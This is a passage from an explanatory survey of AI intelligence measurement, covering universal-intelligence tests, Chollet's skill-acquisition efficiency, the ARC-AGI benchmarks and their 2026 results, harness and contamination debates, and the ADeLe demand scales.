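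Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the weight of future rewards. With the settings in the trials, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.35$, and all values starting at 2, a reward of 1 lowers the first estimate from 2 to 1.985. (The program converted rewards to a scale from 0 to 2, on which 1 is neutral.)

In one environment with eight cells, Q-learning reached an average reward of about 0.63 after 10,000 steps. A random agent averaged 0. A program that moved to Good's cell whenever Good was in an adjacent cell averaged about 0.5, and an "oracle" that foresaw Good's next move averaged 0.83. Over 300 environments, Q-learning did worse as complexity rose, while the other three were barely affected. The test therefore gave sensible results for programs.

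In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) then gave the test to 20 students and staff from a university department. Each person went through seven environments, which had three to nine cells and lasted 20 to 80 steps, for 350 steps in total. The researchers ran Q-learning in the same seven environments as each person. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so nothing on the screen revealed which character was Good. To keep the trial short and simple, the researchers left out the adaptive procedure and ignored speed.

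People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published statistics imply a 95% interval for the difference from about 0.05 in favour of people to 0.09 in favour of the program. Either could therefore have been better, but the interval excludes the large human advantage one would expect from a test of general intelligence. Rewards tended to fall as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

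The comparison favoured the program in one respect. To choose $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tried 400 combinations, each in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, or 4 billion steps in all. People had no practice. In a questionnaire that Insa Cabrera describes, most said they hadn't understood how the exercises worked until about halfway through. By then the sequences were getting longer, and people found them hard to memorise. Some also said the colours of the cells had distracted them.

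### The environments or the definition

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was not general enough. They mainly blamed the choice of environments, arguing that a distribution that favours short programs makes rich interaction almost impossible, even in complex environments. They wanted more environments in which agents build on earlier knowledge, react to one another and need social skills. More broadly, they concluded that a test can work for people and for machines separately and still fail to put them on one scale.

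Legg and Veness defended the definition of universal intelligence, saying that the trial departed considerably from it because the environments didn't come from a general programming language. They suspected that people did badly because the environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better. The details of the trial support them. Good and Evil followed sequences of randomly chosen actions whose average length equalled the number of cells, so a person in the largest environment had to discover and remember about nine arbitrary moves. This tests memory more than the ability to find the regular patterns that Occam's razor favours.

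The trial is therefore poor evidence against Legg and Hutter's definition. But if testers fix the test by rejecting environments because people don't beat a simple program in them, they are assuming that people are more intelligent, and the new test can't be independent evidence that they are. Testers could instead accept the result and say that people have little advantage in short, unfamiliar tasks where their knowledge is useless. To decide whether to change the test or accept the result, they need a reason for choosing environments that doesn't depend on who wins.

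Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had already suggested one such reason. Animals evolved among other animals, so a realistic test should contain other agents. Testers could first measure agents alone and then put agents of similar intelligence into the same environments to compete or cooperate. But the score would then depend partly on the other agents, which brings back the problem of choosing a population.

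Insa Cabrera tried a simple version by putting the random agent, the follower, the oracle and Q-learning into the same environments. Q-learning did worse than it had alone, because its table had to distinguish many more situations. Three characters in a space of nine cells can be arranged in at most $9^3 = 729$ ways, and six in up to $9^6 = 531{,}441$. Q-learning could not ignore the other agents' positions, although they were mostly irrelevant.

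### Universal psychometrics

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues proposed the name *universal psychometrics* for research of this kind. *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) defines it as the evaluation of cognitive abilities in any kind of subject, including animals, machines, and hybrids or groups of them. It requires a measure that means the same thing for every subject, but not a single test that suits them all.

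To illustrate the difficulty, Hernández-Orallo cites an earlier study that predicted people's intelligence from their likes on social networks. The predictions correlated at 0.39 with measured intelligence, and liking curly fries was one of the best signs of high intelligence. A bot could copy the likes of intelligent people without having any intelligence, so the relation may hold only for humans.

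### Capability and generality

Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) develops universal psychometrics at length. As in the revised C-test, a task's difficulty is the complexity of the simplest *policy*, or way of behaving, that does acceptably well on it. Go is a difficult task because playing it well takes a complicated policy, even though its rules are short.

In the eight-cell environment, the difficulty of the task depends on what average reward counts as performing "acceptably". If 0.45 is enough, the task is easy, because the agent can follow the rule "move to Good's cell when it is next door". That rule fails if the standard is 0.8. The agent then has to predict Good's moves, so an adequate policy probably has to include the nine-action sequence.

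Once each task has a difficulty, testers can plot an agent's success rate $\psi(h)$ against difficulty $h$. They can then separate two properties that an average score mixes together. *Capability* is the area under the curve, and *generality* is high when the agent succeeds at almost everything up to some difficulty and fails at almost everything above it. Take two agents and a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10:

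| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success from 0 to 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Success from 4 to 6 | 50% | 50% |
| Success from 6 to 10 | 0% | 50% |
| **Capability** | **5** | **5** |
| **Spread** | **1** | **5** |
| **Generality** | **1** | **0.2** |

Both agents succeed on half the tasks overall. The *spread* measures how gradually success declines as tasks get harder:

$$\text{spread} = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \left(\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh\right)^2}.$$

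For agent A, the first integral is 13 and the second is 5, so the spread is $\sqrt{26 - 25} = 1$. For agent B, the spread is $\sqrt{50 - 25} = 5$. Generality is one divided by the spread. If each kind of task has a difficulty limit beyond which the agent fails, capability is the average limit and the spread is the standard deviation of the limits. Agent B could be a specialist that masters half the kinds of task up to a difficulty of 10 and can't do the others at all.

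Unlike the general factor, this measure of generality applies to a single agent and doesn't depend on how a population varies. But testers can't tell from the curve alone why an agent has low generality. Agent B could also be a system with a 50% chance of success on every task, and testers would have to look at its results on individual tasks to find out.

The results also depend on the units of difficulty. Squaring each difficulty and dividing the result by ten keeps the tasks in the same order and the scale between 0 and 10, but agent A's capability falls to 2.6 while agent B's stays at 5, so they no longer tie. Bits are a principled unit of difficulty, though the number of bits still depends on the reference machine.

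In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and several colleagues applied the measures of capability and generality to people, other animals and AI systems. They found that the two can vary separately, and that some very specialised agents are highly capable. Finding the simplest adequate policy is rarely feasible for realistic tasks, so applications generally need a substitute, such as a feature that makes the task harder. Hernández-Orallo's more recent work uses fixed scales to rate how much of each ability an item demands.

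## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

None of the measures so far accounts for a system's prior knowledge or practice. In the trial against people, for example, Q-learning had 4 billion steps of tuning, which its score did not reflect. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can "buy" skill at any task they know in advance. They can do this with data, by training a program on millions of games of chess, or with built-in knowledge, by writing the solution into the program, as Sanghi and Dowe did for number series. Either way, the program becomes skilled at that task but may fail at the next one.

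Chollet therefore proposes to measure *skill-acquisition efficiency*, meaning how much new skill a system gains for the experience and prior knowledge it uses. Suppose two people practise a new card game until each wins half the time. One needs ten hands and the other three hundred. They have the same skill, but the first person learned far more efficiently, unless that person had already spent years playing a game with nearly the same rules.

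### The parts of the formula

Chollet separates a learner from the *skill program* it produces, and attributes intelligence to the learner and skill to the program. For a video game, the learner might be an algorithm that trains neural networks, and the skill program would be the finished network, which then has to play new levels without further training.

The formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Let $S$ be the shortest skill program that does well enough at a task, and let $H(S)$ be its length in bits. $H(S \mid X)$ is the number of bits needed to specify $S$ given $X$.

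*Priors* are the share of the solution that the learner's initial state $L_0$ already supplies:

$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid L_0)}{H(S)}.$$

*Experience* is the relevant new information that the learner receives during training, again as a share of the solution. If $L_t$ is the learner's state at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data it gets there, then

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \left[ H(S \mid L_t) - H(S \mid L_t, d_t) \right].$$

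Noise adds nothing to $E$, and neither does an example that the learner has already absorbed. But if a slow learner has to see the same example five times, each viewing adds to $E$.

*Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution that is still missing if one has both the learner's initial state and $T$, the shortest program that is perfect on the training examples:

$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid T, L_0)}{H(S)}.$$

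Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. The rule "true if above zero" is very short and fits both, but it fails on a new point at −0.1 whose label is true. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets the new point right. Being ready for surprises takes extra bits, so the simplest rule that fits the past may not be good enough. (The C-test, by contrast, counts the simplest pattern as the right answer.)

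The intelligence of a learner is then an average over tasks:

$$I = \operatorname{Avg}_{\text{tasks}} \left[ \omega\,\theta \sum_C p_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the required level of skill, $\omega$ is the value one places on reaching it, and the sum runs over the courses of training $C$ that bring the learner to that level, each with probability $p_C$. A learner that succeeds only half the time therefore gets about half the credit. Suppose that the shortest adequate solution to a task takes 1,000 bits, and that three learners all reach the required skill:

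| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Well prepared | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The well-prepared learner starts with 900 of the 1,000 bits, so it can be missing at most 100, and its generalization difficulty can't be much above 0.1. Built-in knowledge counts against a learner because it both raises the denominator and limits the numerator.

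Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, and they depend on the reference machine. The average also depends on which tasks are included and how much each is valued. Chollet accepts this dependence and rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale, arguing that human tasks are the only range we can meaningfully assess. People are also specialists. They are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

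Efficiency may not be the whole of intelligence. A doctor with forty years of experience may learn new skills slowly and still diagnose brilliantly. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet himself presents his definition as a useful one, not as the only true one.

### A grid puzzle

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), is meant to give every test taker the same small amount of experience and to rely only on knowledge that everyone has, though it doesn't compute the formula. Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and draw the result cell by cell. The puzzles contain no words or arrows. They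 assume only that the test taker understands that objects hold together, that some things pursue goals, and that they know the basics of number and geometry. Some developmental psychologists think people are born with this "core knowledge".

In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. A simplified version might have these three examples:

- In a row of eight cells, red is in the 1st and blue in the 5th. In the output, red is in the 4th.
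- In another row of eight, red is in the 8th and blue in the 2nd. In the output, red is in the 3rd.
- In a column of six cells, red is at the top and blue at the bottom. In the output, red is in the 5th cell, just above blue.

After the first example, the rule could be "red moves three cells to the right". The second example excludes that, because red moves five cells to the left, and the third shows that the rule also works vertically. The new grid has six rows and six columns. A red bar covers columns 2 to 4 of the top row, and the only blue cell is in column 3 of row 5. The answer is to move the whole bar down to row 4, where its middle cell touches the blue one.

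Every red object in the examples is a single cell, so the examples fit another rule equally well, in which each red *cell* moves on its own until it touches blue. That rule would break up the bar, since its outer cells have nothing below them to touch. People hardly consider it because they assume that objects hold together. A system without that assumption would have to get it from somewhere else, so the test needs to state which priors it relies on.

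The score on ARC-AGI-1 is the share of puzzles solved, so it measures skill after very little experience rather than efficiency itself. Chollet also noted that nobody had measured the generalization difficulty of the puzzles or shown that scores predict anything outside the test, and that it was uncertain whether the puzzles captured people's innate knowledge correctly. He suggested that a better test would let the test taker ask for new examples and would measure how much feedback it needed before it could solve any new example.

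### Three versions and their human testers

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on the benchmark and has released two more versions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes all three versions.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Infer a rule from example grids | The same, with several steps or interacting rules | Play an unfamiliar game without instructions |
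| Time people take | About 30 seconds | About 5 minutes | Median of 7.4 minutes per attempt |
| Human testers | Three people with high IQs | Over 400 untrained people | Ten members of the public per game |
| Score | Share of tasks solved | Share of tasks solved | Number of actions compared with people |

The evidence that people can solve the first version was weak. Each puzzle was solved by at least one of the three testers, which shows only that the puzzles are solvable. The testing for the second version was much broader.

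In ARC-AGI-3, the test taker sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the earlier ones introduced. To keep the games distinct, the developers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They also required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, with some leeway for the first level.

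The foundation states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers completed every level of each game. A game that any given person has only a 20% chance of finishing would still have a 62% chance of passing this check. The claim therefore doesn't imply that a typical person could complete all the games, although six or more testers did finish many of them.

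### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the definition than the earlier versions because it measures how much a system has to do before it succeeds. The unit is an action in the game, and actions spent on exploring count as much as actions spent on carrying out a plan. The foundation calls the score *relative human action efficiency*. If a person needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the system needs $a$, the score for the level is

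$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

If a person takes 10 actions and a system takes 100, the system earns $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. With 20 actions it would earn 25%. The foundation chose the square because a plain ratio would give half marks to a system that needs twice as many actions as a person. In official runs, the system with 100 actions wouldn't finish the level, because testers stop a model after five times as many actions as the person took. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore $(1/5)^2$, or 4%.

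The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. If a person needs 20 actions and a system finds a bug that wins in 2, the system gets the same credit as if it had needed about 17. (The foundation gives the maximum for a level as 115%, but the formula squares the limit and so allows 132%.)

Later levels count for more. With five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Suppose a system matches the human number of actions on the first two levels, needs twice as many on the third and four times as many on the fourth, and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is

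$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.0625 + 5 \times 0}{15} \approx 27\%.$$

A second cap limits a game's score to the combined weight of the completed levels. Even if the system had beaten people by a wide margin on the first four levels, it could not have scored more than 10/15, or 67%.

Because the score squares efficiency, one can't read the total as a share of games won. A system would score about 63% if it completed every level with 26% more actions than people, but a system that was as efficient as people and failed many of the final levels might get the same score.

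### Results in 2026

Systems needed five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1. In 2020, the best competition entry solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. OpenAI's 2024 language model GPT-4o scored only 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

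Scores rose much faster on ARC-AGI-3. When the test launched in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The table gives scores under the foundation's standard set-up and with software that preserves the model's reasoning between actions.

| Month | Model | Standard | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
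| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The May score comes from Kamradt's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote each game's rules in compact symbols and developed a shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves.

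The December scores are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports the results of the year's competitions. Entrants must publish their programs and run them offline on limited hardware. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 Grand Prize with 91.25%, and three other teams passed the 85% target, which nobody had reached in the two previous years. (Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the top score would have won even below 85%, because this was the last year of competition on these puzzles.) The best entry on ARC-AGI-3, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and that Grand Prize remains unclaimed. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones.

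### The model or its harness

The same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has two December scores that differ by 30 points because of the harness, the software around the model.

At launch, the foundation said that official scores would use no harness. It wanted to test how a system handles a problem that nobody has prepared it for, as a person does on a first visit to the testing centre. Scores obtained with a harness designed for these games would partly reflect the intelligence of the harness's designers. As an extreme example, the foundation published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

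The foundation also tested a more serious harness, which researchers at Duke University had developed on three of the games. It lets a model search its own history by writing code. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one further game, but stayed at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three that the foundation names as the harness's targets, so the results suggest that the gains carry over unevenly to unseen games, although the foundation concluded that they don't carry over. The results also show that a model that scores 0% on a game without a harness may be able to play it very well with one.

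OpenAI made its case in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the details in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the plan behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the history instead of cutting it off. In its tests, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as much text. The 38.3% isn't directly comparable with official scores, because OpenAI's starting point of 13.3% is well above the official 7.8%.

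OpenAI's argument is persuasive, though limited. Human testers could remember their plan from one keypress to the next, and any customer can use both settings. The Decoder reported that Chollet largely agreed and said general-purpose settings were acceptable if testers disclosed them along with the cost. He also saw "a potential parity issue", because each company has its own way of preserving reasoning.

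By September ARC Prize was publishing scores for two set-ups. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter uses the company's own method of retaining the model's reasoning, in a form that outsiders can't read. At the same "high" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The standard score is fairer for comparing companies, though it depends partly on how well the model takes notes. The adapter score reflects the company's whole product rather than the model alone, and is better evidence of what that system can do.

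A harness can also make up for a weaker model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card. Its agents tested hypotheses a few moves at a time and kept files of the rules they had confirmed or ruled out. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, which is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, but it played different games and had far more preparation for this kind of task.

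The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. The foundation notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique, and that developers later trained models to do it unprompted. It expects the most general harness ideas to become part of models in the same way.

### Practice on similar tasks

A secret test set stops a model from memorising the answers. It is also meant to stop developers from raising scores simply by training on more data, but the foundation believes that this has happened anyway with reasoning models on ARC-AGI-1 and 2. In its view, these models can reason well in any field where they have enough knowledge and a program can check the answers. A developer can therefore have a model invent grid puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, almost any secret puzzle will resemble one the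 model has practised.

The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles store each colour as a number, and the prompt gave the model only the numbers, without mentioning ARC. Yet the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct ARC colours for those numbers. This strongly suggests that its training data contained a lot of ARC material. It doesn't show how much of the model's score came from that material, or whether Google targeted the test.

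Such practice before the test raises a system's priors and lowers the puzzles' generalization difficulty. Under the formula, the system should therefore get little credit for solving them, but the benchmark gives it full credit.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, a split meant to prevent this. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. Developers can still build thousands of games in the same general style and train on them. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra's developers did so. The competition shows that preparing for this kind of game improves scores even on private games, since purpose-built systems with modest hardware reached over 70%.

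Systems with little training may reveal more about efficiency, despite their lower scores. For *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the benchmark's own puzzles. Vakde considers ARC-AGI-1 still unsolved as a test of learning from little data. On Chollet's definition, a score of 44% after training on about a thousand puzzles could reflect more intelligence than a score of 90% after training on much of the internet.

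Built-in knowledge can also give a system some skill. The program in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* has no neural network, but it has built-in pattern detectors based on core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Chollet had recommended building in core knowledge, so this is less of a shortcut than hand-written solutions would be. Still, nobody has measured how much the detectors contribute to the solutions.

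### What an action count leaves out

The foundation says that action efficiency is a proxy for all the resources a system might use, including data, time, computing and risk. But reasoning and tool calls inside the model don't count as actions, so a system could simulate ten thousand possible games before each move and still get a perfect score.

ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. Human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most $21 per game. The model therefore cost at least sixteen times as much per game, though fees are a crude measure of human effort.

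The published costs also give some support to counting actions. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. More reasoning per move saved so many moves that the whole run cost less, so at least for this model, taking fewer actions went with using fewer resources overall.

Prior training is a bigger omission. Suppose the quick learner and the well-prepared learner from the earlier example both complete a game in 30 actions. ARC-AGI-3 gives them the same score, while the formula gives the quick learner almost ten times as much credit. Chollet writes that researchers shouldn't use a test of this kind on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. A language model trained on a large part of the internet, including many descriptions of games, almost certainly has more than core knowledge. People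 bring acquired knowledge too, and many of those tested will have played video games. It is fair to conclude from the 2026 scores that the best systems now work out unfamiliar games in as few moves as people do, given what each has already learned.

### Which people set the standard

The human number of actions, $h$, also involves a choice. For each level, the foundation ranks only the testers who completed it by their number of actions and uses the middle tester's number. If two testers are in the middle, it uses the higher number.

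Suppose five of the ten testers complete a level, in 20, 25, 30, 45 and 60 actions, and the baseline is 30. The formula gives the first two testers 132% each, the third 100%, the fourth 44% and the fifth 25%. With zeros for the other five, the average is 43%. A score of 100% on this level is well above the testers' average, and a model that scores 70% could be better at it than most people. This gap is largest on late levels, where only the most able testers remain to set the baseline.

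The testers' incentives have the opposite effect. Testers earned a bonus for solving a game but nothing extra for solving it in few moves, and they had a soft limit of 20 minutes. Under those conditions, it makes sense to press a key and see what happens instead of thinking for a minute first. People penalized for each action would probably use fewer, which would lower the baseline and every model's score.

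## Ability profiles on fixed demand scales

A score on ARC-AGI-3 shows how few moves a system needs to work out unfamiliar games. It doesn't explain the system's failures, and it is little help in predicting how the system would do on a chemistry exam. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to do both, called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). ADeLe rates how much each test item demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the demand level at which its success rate falls to 50%. These ratings measure difficulty more crudely than the program lengths that Hernández-Orallo, a co-author, had proposed earlier, but one can produce them for any question in text.

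### The rubrics and their levels

Each scale has a *rubric*, a written guide that describes the demand and gives about three example tasks for each level from 0 to 5+.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Elemental abilities (11) | Attention and search; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; abstraction and learning; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; identifying relevant information; understanding other minds; quantitative reasoning; logical reasoning; spatial reasoning |
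| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences; formal sciences; social sciences and humanities; applied sciences and professions; everyday knowledge |
| Extraneous demands (2) | Atypicality (how unusual the item is); volume (how long a competent person would need) |

Extraneous demands make an item harder without requiring more of an ability. If an item consists of ten easy additions that must all be answered correctly, the volume goes up but the arithmetic gets no harder. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for guessing on multiple-choice questions.

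These are examples of the levels on three of the scales:

| Level | Natural sciences | Quantitative reasoning | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No science needed | Name a common pet | Name the capital of Austria |
| 1 | Day and night | Count the eggs in a small basket | Say which day follows Monday |
| 2 | The water cycle | Take 20% off a $50 shirt | Infer that whales are warm-blooded because all mammals are |
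| 3 | Newton's laws of motion | Work out how long bacteria take to multiply from 100 to 10,000 | Combine three statements about reptiles, snakes and pets |
| 4 | Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium in genetics | Solve a second-order differential equation | Put seven albums in order under five conditions |
| 5+ | String theory | Build a model to forecast the stock market | Apply voting rules with nested exceptions |

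The levels are meant to reflect how few people succeed. An item is at level $l$ if $l$ is the lowest number for which at least 95% of random groups of $10^l$ people would include someone who gets it right. (The paper prints "highest", but a larger group is more likely to include such a person, so only "lowest" makes sense.) Suppose 5% of people can answer a question. A group of 10 includes at least one of them 40% of the time and a group of 100 more than 99% of the time, so the question is at level 2. Roughly one person in 10 succeeds at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4.

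Zhou and colleagues took this rule from statistics on how many people reach each stage of education, then extended it to all the scales without measuring success rates. The rule fits some scales badly. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test taker has to say where Sally will look. The rubric rates this question level 4 for understanding other minds, but far more than one person in 1,000 can answer it, so a 4 on that scale doesn't mean the same as a 4 in natural sciences.

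*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to correct this by tying the levels to people's success rates on public test items. The test-takers are not typical of the world population, so the method has to extrapolate from their results, allowing for factors such as differences in schooling and language and what people forget after they leave school.

### Language models as raters

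The ADeLe battery contains 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, so rating every item on all 18 scales takes 289,944 ratings. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so a single person would need at least 2,900 hours to rate the whole battery. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the items instead.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 items, with three people per item, and discussed any large disagreements until they reached a consensus. Agreement was measured with $r_{WG}$, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and 0 if their ratings vary as much as random ones. It averaged 0.83 among the people before discussion, and 0.86 between their consensus and GPT-4o. That is good agreement by the usual standard, but two raters who always differed by exactly one level on a six-level scale would also get about 0.83.

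All five people co-wrote the paper, so the check doesn't show that outsiders would read the rubrics the same way. When GPT-4o and the consensus differed by two levels or more, GPT-4o's rating was always higher. For a biology question about fertilisation, for example, the people gave a 0 for applied sciences and GPT-4o gave a 4.

A language model may rate as easy the items that language models tend to get right. In a supplement, Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4o's disagreements with the human consensus had almost no correlation on average with its own failures on the items (−0.06). DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the consensus nearly as well (0.83), and its ratings were about as useful for prediction. A much smaller model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, did worse at both. These results suggest that the ratings don't depend on something peculiar to GPT-4o. They don't rule out errors that all language models share,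 and they are least reassuring at level 5+, where both the human raters and the models may understand the items too poorly to rate them.

### What benchmarks demand

An item set's *demand profile* is the distribution of its ratings on each scale. Zhou and colleagues apply two criteria to it. A benchmark is *sensitive* to an ability if the demand for that ability has a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. It is *specific* if the mean demand is below 2 on every scale that it isn't meant to measure. None of the 20 benchmarks met both criteria for what it was meant to measure, and six weren't sensitive to any ability.

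| Benchmark | Stated target | Sensitive to | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logical reasoning, abstraction, attention, identifying relevant information | 34.4% |
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences | 73.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | Knowledge of applied sciences | 87.6% |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention and search | 88.0% |
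| TimeQA | Reasoning about the timing of events | Everyday knowledge | 89.0% |
| SAT | Critical thinking and problem solving | Atypicality | 98.3% |

The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and a benchmark that fails them isn't always flawed. A benchmark with half its items at level 4 for logical reasoning and half at level 5 has a standard deviation of only 0.5, but it would be a good test for a system with an ability of 4.5. Hard reasoning problems also tend to require critical thinking and close attention, so a test of advanced reasoning can hardly avoid high demands on other scales.

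Demand profiles are more convincing as an explanation of why benchmarks with the same label give such different results. One small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, got 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH. People cite all of these as tests of reasoning, so a researcher could use different scores to argue that the model can or can't reason. But a typical GSM8K item needs only level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, while hard OlymMATH items mostly need level 4. GPQA is difficult mainly because of the scientific knowledge it requires.

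### The curve of success against demand

To measure ability on one scale, one would ideally use items that demand nothing else, but such items are rare. Zhou and colleagues instead keep an item at level $l$ on the scale only if none of its other demands exceeds $l$. For knowledge of natural sciences, this leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 items. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling logistic curve,

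$$P(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(d - a)}},$$

where $d$ is the demand, $k$ the steepness and $a$ the level at which success is 50%. The ability score is the area under the curve, which is close to $a$ if the curve starts near 100%. If it is flat, the two differ. With $a = 4$, the area is 4.0 for $k = 1$ but 4.9 for $k = 0.3$.

Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences and an average accuracy of 62% on the items for that scale. Repeating the level-5 items 500 times would lower its average accuracy to below 40%, but would not change its success rate at any level or its ability.

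The model's 18 abilities form its *ability profile*. Zhou and colleagues calculated profiles for 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason step by step were better at quantitative and logical reasoning, at identifying relevant information and at understanding other minds. In two model families, the largest model was little better than the second-largest on almost every scale.

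Ability scores above 5 are extrapolations, because the rubrics stop at 5+, the battery contains few good items at that level, and the fit assumes that success reaches zero at level 20. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, was the strongest of the 15 models and already had scores in this range.

Zhou and colleagues also intend the scales to have meaningful ratios, so that level 6 demands twice as much as level 3. They take this to mean that doubling the demand halves the log odds of success, but their curve doesn't have that property. With $a = 4$ and $k = 1$, the log odds are 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4. It is safer to interpret only the differences between levels.

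### Predicting the answer to one question

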